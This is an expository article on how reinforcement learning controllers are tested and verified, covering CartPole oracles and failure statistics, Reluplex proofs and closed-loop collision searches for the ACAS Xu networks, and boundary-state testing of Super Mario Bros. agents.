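# How reinforcement learning systems are tested, specified and tuned

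## What there is to test in a learned controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that score well. Researchers have trained programs this way to play games, control robots and drive cars. The trained programs are awkward to test because nobody writes down what they should do in each situation. A tester can check a payroll program by working out a salary by hand, but a learned controller usually has no list of correct actions to check against, so its testers need another way to define what counts as wrong.

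### CartPole and the formal model

The standard small example is CartPole. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Most people use the version in Gymnasium, a library of practice environments, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page sets out its rules. At each step the controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It outputs 0 to push left or 1 to push right. Every step, including the last, earns a reward of 1. The four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or at 500 steps (200 in the older version).

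The learned decision-maker is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*: here, a simulated cart, pole and track. One run from start to end is an *episode*. Researchers describe the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process, which Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple:

M = ⟨S, A, R, P, γ, S_init⟩

S is the set of states, which in CartPole is all combinations of the four numbers. A is the set of actions, left and right. P is the transition function, which gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states) from the current state and action. R is the reward function, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and S_init is the set of starting states. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

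A *policy*, π, is the rule that maps a state to an action. Nowadays it is usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return. In the discounted form that Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, use, this is

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and E stands for the average over everything random: the start, the transitions and the policy itself if it picks actions by chance. A small γ favours quick gains, and a value near 1 gives later rewards almost full weight. With γ set to 1, the return in CartPole is just the number of steps the episode lasted.

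### Four things to test

The first thing that can be tested is the training program, the ordinary source code that runs the simulator, adds up rewards and adjusts the network. It can contain ordinary bugs, such as a sign error. But a correct training program can still produce a bad policy. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) points out that repairing the source code does not prevent failures caused by an imperfect policy or by chance in the environment. This is the motivation for its tool STARLA, which searches for failing episodes.

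A tester can also check the trained policy by itself, as a function. For example, if the input describes a pole that leans right and is falling further right, the policy should output a push to the right. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, found that most work on verifying neural networks deals with single calls of this kind, as one would for an image classifier.

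Testing single calls to a policy misses how each action changes the next input. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues give an example with two states. In each state, action *b* leads to the goal and action *a* leads to the other state. If the number of steps doesn't matter, choosing *a* once is harmless because the goal can still be reached from the other state. But a policy that chooses *a* in both states moves back and forth forever. Checking each decision separately would not reveal this fault, so the policy has to be run together with its environment, in what engineers call a closed loop.

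Finally, some systems keep learning after release. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical side of deployed systems, describes a cycle in which the system learns online while in use, its developers analyse the data between deployments, and then they redesign and redeploy it. The policy may have changed since it was tested at release, so the thing to test becomes the learning process.

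### The parts of a test

For the closed loop, Betten and colleagues define a *test case* as a pair, x = (s₀, key), where s₀ is a starting state and the key fixes all the pseudo-random numbers the simulator will use. The tester sets the simulator to s₀, lets the policy act until the episode ends, and records the trajectory of states, actions and rewards. An *oracle* then takes the trajectory and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The setup also includes a budget, such as a maximum number of episodes, and a measure of how good a set of tests is.

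Random testing, the simplest method, picks starting states by chance. Search-based methods use the results of earlier runs to pick more promising ones. Adversarial methods tamper with what the agent observes. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a spaceship lander that fires its engine too late because its altimeter reads too high.

Random testing matters even to people who never intend to rely on it, because a guided method is worth using only if it beats random testing for the same amount of testing. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared random testing with their guided method, STARLA, on CartPole. Over 5,441 episodes, random testing found 1,789 failing episodes on average and STARLA found 2,367. STARLA's search also started from 1,500 random episodes that were not included in that total, but it still came out ahead when the team counted them. About a third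 of the random episodes failed, so failures were common for this agent, and the result is only weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a well-trained one.

The oracle involves more judgement. A *failure* is a bad outcome in a run, and a *fault* is the defect in the policy or training program that causes it. Zolfagharian and colleagues use "functional fault" for an episode containing an unsafe state, which is a failure in the sense used here. Their CartPole oracle counts a failure whenever the cart travels more than 2.4 units from the centre, whatever the reward so far, because running off the track could cause damage. It treats a fallen pole as normal, so although their agent lasted only 124 of 200 steps on average, none of its fallen poles counted as failures. An engineer who cared about keeping the pole up would write a different oracle and get a different failure count from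 the same runs.

Sometimes nobody can write an oracle, which software testers call the oracle problem. One way around it is metamorphic testing, which compares two runs and checks a relation between them. In Gross and colleagues' example, the tester increases gravity and expects the lander to use more thrust. If it doesn't, that points to a defect, even though nobody knows the right amount of thrust for either run.

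A failure also does not prove that the policy is at fault. If CartPole starts with the pole at 11.9 degrees and falling fast, no controller can keep it up. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) gives the more practical example of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages, where the policy may be poor or the task may be infeasible as set. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore call a state a bug only if some other policy would do better from it. This definition is exact, but checking it can require solving the same problem that led people to use learning. Betten and colleagues use an easier check. They run a set of different policies on each candidate test and keep the test only if at least one policy passes. This guarantees that every remaining test is solvable, but it also discards solvable tests that every policy in the set fails.

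Deciding when to stop testing is the least settled part. Testers of ordinary software often look at *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have executed. This works badly for a neural network, where a single input may run nearly all the code, so testers of policies measure how much of the possible behaviour they have seen. On CartPole, one could divide the range of positions and angles into cells and count the cells visited. Mazouni and Gotlieb examine a version that scores each test by how much its sequence of states differs from those of earlier tests. Either measure can rise without the tests finding a new failure. Earlier studies cited in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that even for ordinary code, coverage correlates only weakly with the ability to detect faults, and that in mature test suites the share of code executed can exceed the share checked by up to 51 percentage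 points.

### Averages and rare failures

Machine learning has its own pass mark for CartPole, an average of at least 475 steps over 100 consecutive episodes, according to the documentation of *Fehu_envs.Cartpole*, a version for the OCaml programming language. An agent can pass even if it drops the pole after ten steps in five of those episodes, because reaching the 500-step limit in the other 95 brings its average to 475.5.

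Rarer failures vanish from the average altogether. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 10,000 starts, again after ten steps, and balances to the limit in all the others. Its expected return is 499.95. The chance that 1,000 independent random tests all miss the failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90 percent. With 10,000 tests the chance of missing it is still 37 percent, and it takes roughly 30,000 to bring it down to 5 percent. Read the other way, 1,000 passes in a row support only the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, or 1 in 330. Even this assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the starts in real use. CartPole's random starts all lie within 0.05 of zero, and a million of them would reveal nothing about a cart that someone sets down near the end of the track.

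*ProbTest* (2025) bases a testing method on this kind of calculation. It chooses the number of runs so that a bug will show up with a stated probability. Its evaluation includes several reinforcement learning cases, and ran each trained policy 100,000 times to get its true failure rate. One policy broke its required property in 0.2 percent of runs, and the method caught it in 99 of 100 attempts, against a target of 95. An early test result may not hold after a little more training. The violation rate for that property was 1.1 percent after 10 episodes of training, 71.5 percent after 30 and 0.2 percent after 50.

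### Why the reward cannot serve as the oracle

Although the environment already scores every run, the return is an unreliable basis for deciding what passes, because the reward is a training signal, chosen fairly freely to help an agent learn. For example, the Farama Foundation offers CartPole with an alternative reward of 0 for each step and −1 for the step on which the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The task is the same, but without discounting, an agent that fails at step 10 and one that fails at step 499 both score −1, whereas the usual reward gives them 10 and 499. Neither scheme distinguishes a fallen pole from a cart that has left the track, the only distinction that mattered to Zolfagharian and colleagues.

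Reward and safety can also conflict. In an example from the same paper, a driverless car that ignores stop signs arrives sooner and may collect more reward for it. A penalty for unsafe actions does not solve this, because the total reward can still be acceptable. A tester needs a *specification*, a statement of required behaviour that does not depend on what the agent does. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that it will often make sense to test for something other than the training objective, because a learned driver must avoid crashes but cannot be expected to achieve the best possible travel time.

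### What one failed run is worth

In CartPole, only the starting state is random. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state, a starting state that leads to failure will do so every time, which gives the tester a reproducible case. In many other systems, the policy or the environment may also behave randomly, so the same test can fail on one run and pass on another. Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, a driving simulator, because it randomly chooses which way other vehicles turn at an intersection.

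A single failed run then shows little more than that the probability of failure from that start is above zero; it could be 5 percent or 95. Repeating the run helps, but slowly. If the true rate is 5 percent, twenty repeats will all pass more than a third of the time. Software testers call a test *flaky* if it can both pass and fail on unchanged code. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), a study of statistical programs, ran each test 200 times before classing it as stable, to keep the risk of overlooking a flaky one below 3 percent. Betten and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the simulator's random key and always taking the policy's most likely action. This makes their tests repeatable, but each test covers only one of the random sequences the simulator could produce.

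### What different fields mean by "tested"

Several research communities work on these questions, and they would treat the same CartPole agent differently. In machine learning, testing an agent generally means running it for a number of episodes and reporting the average return. A software tester would want an oracle, a budget and a list of starts from which the agent fails.

Researchers in formal methods try to prove that the property holds for every starting state in a given range, or to find a counterexample. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, and Mazouni and colleagues show in their review that several of the methods need both the network's internals and a formal model of the environment. An intermediate technique, statistical model checking, runs the model many times and gives an estimate with a margin of error. According to researchers at the Stanford AI Lab, methods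 that use a system's internals can give high confidence but do not scale to the large networks in practical use, while methods that treat the system as a black box scale better but give up formal guarantees.

Control and aerospace engineers start from the hazard. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks: find disturbances that make the system fail, find the most likely failure, and estimate the probability of failure. For CartPole, that might mean looking for the gentlest series of gusts that topples the pole, then estimating how often such gusts occur. Certification adds graded safety levels, which RoboticLab's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* describes for cars and aircraft. Under these levels, a braking system has to meet safety goals that its engineers set at the concept stage. An average return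 has no obvious place in that scheme. The fields also share little software. Gross and colleagues found no mature tool that supports the main kinds of policy testing together, which they attribute mostly to how much the methods' requirements differ.

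## Aircraft collision avoidance and formal proof

Researchers who want to prove that a neural controller behaves correctly often study a set of small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tracks a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and advises its own aircraft, the *ownship*, on whether to turn.

The designers of ACAS Xu used dynamic programming rather than reinforcement learning. They described an encounter between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed the best action for every state by working back from the outcomes, which produced a table of advice for every combination of sensor readings. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the table's size at more than 2 gigabytes, a worry for certified avionics hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, without any trial-and-error learning,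 and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

The ACAS Xu networks still became the standard subject for verifying learned controllers. A proof about a trained network depends on its weights, not on how they were obtained, so a policy of the same shape trained by reinforcement learning would pose the same mathematical problem. The networks are also small, and a mistake could cause a collision. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory between the sampled points.

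### Writing a requirement as inequalities

The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, only select which of the 45 networks to use. The chosen network receives the other five:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
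- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The system outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, give the general form of a requirement on such a network f. For a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, it is

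x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind for ACAS Xu. In words, property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. As inequalities, with angles in radians, the input set is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980
v_int ≥ 960

and the output condition is that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. A ψ close to π means that the aircraft fly in opposite directions.

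The inequalities cover a much narrower range of situations than the property's description in words. Two aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart will be within 500 feet, the usual limit for a near mid-air collision, in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only about 2 degrees in that time. The property is a reasonable check on the network's advice, but it applies only when the aircraft are already too close for the advice to help.

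### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To prove property 3, a verifier searches the box defined by the inequalities for a counterexample, an input where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box.

The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when it is negative. Everything else in the network is linear, so linear programming could solve the problem if it were known which units were on. Each ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units, or 300 in total, which gives 2^300 combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in worst-case running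 time.

Their method, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It puts off the choice between on and off for as long as possible:

1. Represent each ReLU by two variables, b for the number going in and f for the number coming out. Write the network's connections as linear equations, and give the variables lower and upper bounds taken from the property.
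2. Set every variable to zero. For now, f need not equal max(0, b).
3. If a variable is out of bounds, move it back and adjust others so that the equations still hold.
4. Once all variables are within bounds, find a unit where f differs from max(0, b) and change one of the two to match. This may push something else out of bounds, in which case return to step 3.
5. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem in two. One branch assumes b ≥ 0 and the other b ≤ 0.
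6. Along the way, use the equations to tighten the bounds. Tighter bounds often settle whether other units are on or off. If some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, abandon the branch.

The search either finds values that satisfy every condition, which are a counterexample, or reaches a contradiction in every branch, which proves the property.

### A network with two units

The small network that Katz and colleagues use as an illustration has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

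b₁ = x, f₁ = max(0, b₁)
b₂ = −x, f₂ = max(0, b₂)
y = f₁ + f₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that y stays below 1.5. The verifier looks for an input with y ≥ 1.5. With two units there are four linear cases:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Possible inputs | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | y = x | 1 |
| off | on | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | y = −x | 1 |
| on | on | x = 0 | y = x − x | 0 |
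| off | off | x = 0 | y = 0 | 0 |

No case reaches 1.5, so the requirement holds.

Reluplex can manage with fewer cases. At the start, f₁ and f₂ can each be as large as 1, so the bounds alone allow y to be 2, although the two units cannot both output 1 for the same x. Reluplex can rule this out by splitting on unit 1. If b₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, so b₂ ≤ 0 and unit 2 must output 0. That leaves y = f₁ ≤ 1, which is a contradiction. If b₁ ≤ 0, unit 1 outputs 0 and y = f₂ ≤ 1, which is also a contradiction. The method therefore doesn't need to split on unit 2. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 percent of the units fixed all the rest.

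If the requirement is changed to y < 0.5, it is false. The search starts with all variables at zero and has to bring y up to 0.5. To keep y = f₁ + f₂ true, it raises f₁ to 0.5. Unit 1 is now inconsistent because b₁ is still 0, so the search raises b₁ to 0.5 as well. The equation b₁ = x then forces x to 0.5, and b₂ becomes −0.5. Unit 2 correctly outputs 0 and every condition holds, so the search has found the counterexample x = 0.5 without having to split.

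### What Reluplex proved

General-purpose solvers did badly on the real networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Two solved none, and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

The ten properties were harder. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex gave an answer.

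| | Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays under a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | holds | 7.8 |
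| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not clear of conflict | 42 | holds | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | fails | 11 |
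| 9 | Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | holds | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so the requirement itself was wrong. Checking property 8 revealed a real defect, an input where the network disagreed with the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

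The size of the input region affects the running time as much as the size of the network does. The attempt to verify Property 7, which covers every distance, angle and speed in the operating range, produced no answer. In another experiment, Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to a fixed input could change the advisory. For one input, proving that they could not took 6 seconds when each of its values could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

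### Collisions in the closed loop

Each of the ten properties covers a single call to a network, but in a real encounter the networks issue a new advisory every second for a minute or more. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks and the aircraft together avoid collisions.

The conditions were chosen to be easy for the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship carries out every advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just beyond the range at which the system becomes active. It counts as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

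Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. To find which of these earlier states would really have led to the collision, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, ran the network at each grid point, and discarded the points where it would have given a different advisory. They then repeated the process from the remaining points. The system is safe if every backward path runs out of points. A path that reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart describes a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

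The proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran took each collision they found and replayed it on the original networks without rounding. The first collisions that also happened without rounding usually turned up in less than a minute.

In one of them, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path and would be safe if it flew straight on. When the aircraft are about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning for most of the next minute, which brings it back into the intruder's path. In another encounter, with a slow intruder, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision. At that moment the angle θ passes 180 degrees and jumps to the other end of its range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely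 cause.

Simulation would have missed the more unusual cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude as each other, and about 1 in 88,000 ended in a collision. When the aircraft also approached vertically, the rate fell to about 1 in 21 million. The fastest ownship in those vertical collisions flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 964. Bak and Tran also point out that a system judged by how many collisions it prevents overall can do well and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

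A proof showed that the rounded system was safe in part of its operating range, with the ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

### Why the proofs and the collisions are compatible

The two results are consistent, as the encounter with the intruder from behind shows. Described in words, property 6 requires the network to advise clear of conflict when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Reluplex proved this property for the same network that advised the fatal right turn at 54,500 feet. But the property's inequalities also require the intruder's heading to be within 0.3 degrees of directly opposite to the ownship's. In the collision the two headings differed by only 17 degrees, so the proof did not cover this input, although the distance, the direction and both speeds satisfied the property's other conditions.

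Comparing the traces of the four published collisions with the definitions of the ten properties shows that no trace ever enters the input region of a property that Reluplex had proved. Property 3, for example, applies only when the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the ownships in the four collisions flew at 111 to 964 feet per second.

Proving properties like number 3 over wider input regions would not have ruled out all collisions. Each such property forbids one advisory in one situation and does not cover the aircraft's later positions, so a network can satisfy it at every step and still advise a turn that leads to a collision a minute later. To rule out collisions, a proof has to include the equations of motion.

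### What verifiers can handle now

Tools for single-input properties have advanced since 2017, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight participating teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on each layer's outputs and splits the problem into branches when the bounds are too loose, much as in the two-unit example. It processes many branches at once on a graphics processor.

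The ACAS Xu networks were still among the benchmarks in 2026. The rules allow at most six hours for all the queries in a benchmark together, while Reluplex had spent 110 hours on property 1 alone. The benchmarks also include VGG-16, an image classifier vastly larger than any ACAS Xu network. Typical queries for image classifiers allow only tiny changes to one picture, which leaves few units undecided, so the inclusion of VGG-16 does not mean that tools can prove any property of a network that size. The limit on network size depends on the region being checked. A verifier may handle a huge network over a tiny region and fail on one with 300 units over a whole operating range. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex towards the convolutional networks used for images.

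Rounding errors still weaken the guarantee. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on accumulated error do not make its answers strictly sound. Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers have now tightened the rule, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision.

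Closed-loop proof is at an earlier stage. The competition's original file format could not express properties that use the same network more than once, as any property of a controller's behaviour over time does. Version 2.0, released in 2026, was designed to remove such limits. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes this as an important safety-critical use of verification.

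The main obstacle to formal proof is the number of successive decisions. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t successive calls to a network with n units is like checking one network with t × n units, so the worst case grows from 2^n to 2^(t·n). The longest collision that Bak and Tran published lasts 159 seconds, and checking it as a single problem would mean checking a network with 47,700 units.

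Researchers have several ways around this, each with its own limitations. Bak and Tran run the network without analysing its inside, so the number of units hardly affects the amount of computation. That depends instead on the number of grid points, which multiplies with every additional state variable. A grid is practical for a handful of variables but not for a camera image. Other methods work forwards, calculating at each step a region that is sure to contain every state the system could reach. This region is usually somewhat too large, and the next step has to start from it. When Bak and Tran reviewed such work on ACAS Xu, it had succeeded only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. An earlier forward analysis of a simpler, related system, with both speeds fixed, took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran's method handled the same two speeds on the larger ACAS Xu networks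 in about a minute, but unlike the earlier analysis, it could not allow for sensor error and pilot delay.

It is also possible to avoid counting steps altogether. Landers and Doryab describe the use of a *barrier certificate*, a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state
E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the system can move from s to s′

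If E starts at or below zero and never increases, the system can never reach an unsafe state. The hard part is finding E. In one method, the proof covers a simpler program that imitates the network, and that program takes over at run time if the network is about to leave the safe region. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a theorem prover for mixed continuous and discrete systems to a neural car controller.

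The feasible time horizon depends on the method, the number of state variables and the size of the starting region, so a general figure in steps or seconds would mean little. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability as a challenge, along with the difficulty of building a correct and useful model of a reinforcement learning agent's environment.

### What a proof assumes about the environment

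Bak and Tran's partial proof holds if the intruder flies straight, the sensors are exact and the ownship turns without delay. In practice, intruders manoeuvre and pilots hesitate before turning. The analysis also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft flying at each other at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that their method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets it starts from.

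A collision found when assuming perfect sensors and a steady intruder is stronger evidence than a proof of safety under the same assumptions. The real system has to handle those conditions, so the collision shows a defect. The proof doesn't show that the system is safe in less favourable conditions.

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, even a simplified model of this kind may be missing. Developers often use reinforcement learning because they have no such model and the agent can learn from a simulator or the real system instead. ACAS Xu had one because its designers needed it to compute the table. Mazouni and colleagues found that some verification methods don't need a model. ProVe, for instance, uses only the network to calculate the share of an input region in which a policy violates a requirement. But this result again covers only single decisions. Proofs about whole runs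 still need the model, and so does model checking, which testers can also use to choose test cases.

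## Super Mario Bros. and the states an agent must escape from

A tester without a mathematical model can still find dangerous situations by playing through the environment. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) did this with the Nintendo game Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right and loses a life by falling into a pit or running into an enemy.

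Before any trained agent is tested, a simple search program solves the level. The program tries one move after another, and when it loses a life, it goes back a little and tries something else. Its final successful run is the *reference trace*. The points where it had to go back show where a player can make a fatal mistake, so the tests start the trained agent at those points and check whether it survives.

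### Boundary states

Tappler and colleagues sort states by what can still happen from them. In an *unsafe* state, the failure has already occurred. From a *bad* state, every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. Mario in mid-air with no way to reach the far side of a pit hasn't failed yet, but he is in a bad state. A *boundary state* s is not bad itself, but a wrong move from it can lead to a bad state:

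s ∉ S_bad, and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some action a and some s′ ∈ S_bad

Starting a test in a bad state would be pointless because any agent would fail it. Escape is possible from a boundary state on the reference trace, as the rest of the trace shows.

### The search on a small grid

This example uses a level seven columns long with a pit in column 5. g3 means the ground in column 3, and a4 means the air above column 4.

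| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 | | goal |
| Ground | start (g1) | g2 | g3 | g4 | pit | g6 | goal |

On the ground, *run* moves the player one column right, and *jump* moves it one column right and up into the air. In the air, either button brings the player down one column further right.

The search is depth-first, which means that it follows one sequence of moves to its end before it tries an alternative. Suppose it always tries *jump* before *run*:

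1. From g1, it jumps to a2 and lands on g3.
2. From g3, it jumps to a4 and comes down in the pit. It goes back to a4, tries the other button and falls into the pit again, so it gives up on a4.
3. It goes back to g3 and runs to g4.
4. From g4, it jumps to a5, lands on g6 and jumps to the goal.

The reference trace is g1, a2, g3, g4, a5, g6, goal. The search had to return to g3, so g3 is a boundary state. The test case is the list of button presses that leads there, *jump, jump*. A tester replays them, hands control to the agent on g3 and watches for a fixed number of steps. An agent fails if it jumps immediately, because it falls into the pit, and passes if it runs to g4 and then jumps.

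If the search tries *run* first, it runs to g4, falls into the pit, goes back to g4 and jumps. Now g4 is the boundary state and g3 is not on the list. Both states fit the definition, but each search finds only one because it records only the mistakes it makes before its first success.

Where the game behaves randomly, the search repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the number of repeats needed to see it with confidence c is

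log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this comes to 22 repeats. The 90 percent applies to one outcome of one action, so a search through thousands of states will still miss some outcomes.

Tappler and colleagues build three test suites from the boundary states. The simple suite has one test per boundary state. The interval suite adds starting points a few steps earlier and later on the reference trace. On the grid, an interval of one step around g3 would add g4, the boundary state that the search had missed. The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and forces every sequence of k actions before the agent takes over. With two actions and k = 2, that makes four tests per boundary state, but the number grows quickly when the agent has more actions.

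### What happened at the boundary states

The agents came from a public tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each saw the last four frames of the game as small greyscale images. It earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost a little for the time it took and lost 25 for dying. Tappler and colleagues trained three versions that could use different buttons. The *2-moves* agent could only run fast and jump to the right. The *basic* agent could also run slowly in either direction. The *right-complex* agent could not run left, but it could press up and down, which gave it the most actions.

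The first level had at least a dozen boundary states. Each test gave the agent 40 steps, and the team ran it ten times, so even the simple suite required at least 120 runs per agent. After 80,000 training episodes, twice as many as the tutorial recommends, the right-complex agent failed about 38 percent of the simple suite's runs and the 2-moves agent 10 percent. Every suite found failures in all three agents. The interval suite also found failures at boundary states where the right-complex agent had passed the simple test.

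Reward only partly predicted failure rates. After 80,000 episodes of training, the 2-moves agent was the safest and also collected the most reward during the tests. But after 20,000 episodes, the safest agent was the basic one, which collected the least. Across all agents, suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and reward was −0.7, so reward accounts for about half of the variation in failure rates.

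An average also doesn't show where an agent fails. An ordinary episode ends at the first death, so an agent that often dies at the third hazard rarely reaches the tenth. Boundary tests start the agent at each hazard separately. The right-complex agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which it had practised most. On the second level, the 2-moves agent was again the safest of the three, but it failed almost every time at several boundary states.

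Tappler and colleagues suspected that the 25-point penalty for dying was too small. To make it matter more, they tried another reward scheme that gave points only for completing sections of the level, defeating enemies and collecting power-ups. After 20,000 episodes, the new agents did worse on the safety tests in every comparison but one. They may simply have learned less, since their general play was also poor.

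The 38 percent was measured from starting points that the search chose, some of which the agent might never reach by itself, so it is not the chance that the agent dies in normal play. Tappler and colleagues argue that a safe agent should not violate safety whatever situation it faces. That standard makes sense for hazards that other people or the weather can create, but less sense for positions that only the search program would get into. They didn't compare their suites with random starting points, so the experiment doesn't show that the search finds more failures than random selection for the same effort.

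Ten repeats give only a rough failure rate. At one boundary state, the simple suite found failures, while a larger suite that included the same test found none.

### Fuzz traces as a standard of play

Surviving a hazard is different from playing well, and nobody knows the highest return an agent could achieve in the game. For a standard of comparison, Tappler and colleagues use *fuzz traces*. Fuzzing is a software-testing technique that produces new inputs by making random changes to old ones. Here the input is the reference trace's list of button presses. Each of 50 generations produces 50 new lists. About three quarters come from inserting, removing, changing or appending presses, and the rest from joining the start of one list to the end of another. Each list gets a score:

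F = 2c + 1.5p + (1 − |n|)

The term c measures how many states the list reaches that no earlier generation visited, p is the reward for progress, and n is the penalty for time. All three are scaled to the current generation. Lists with high scores are more likely to supply material for the next generation, and the best list of each generation becomes a fuzz trace.

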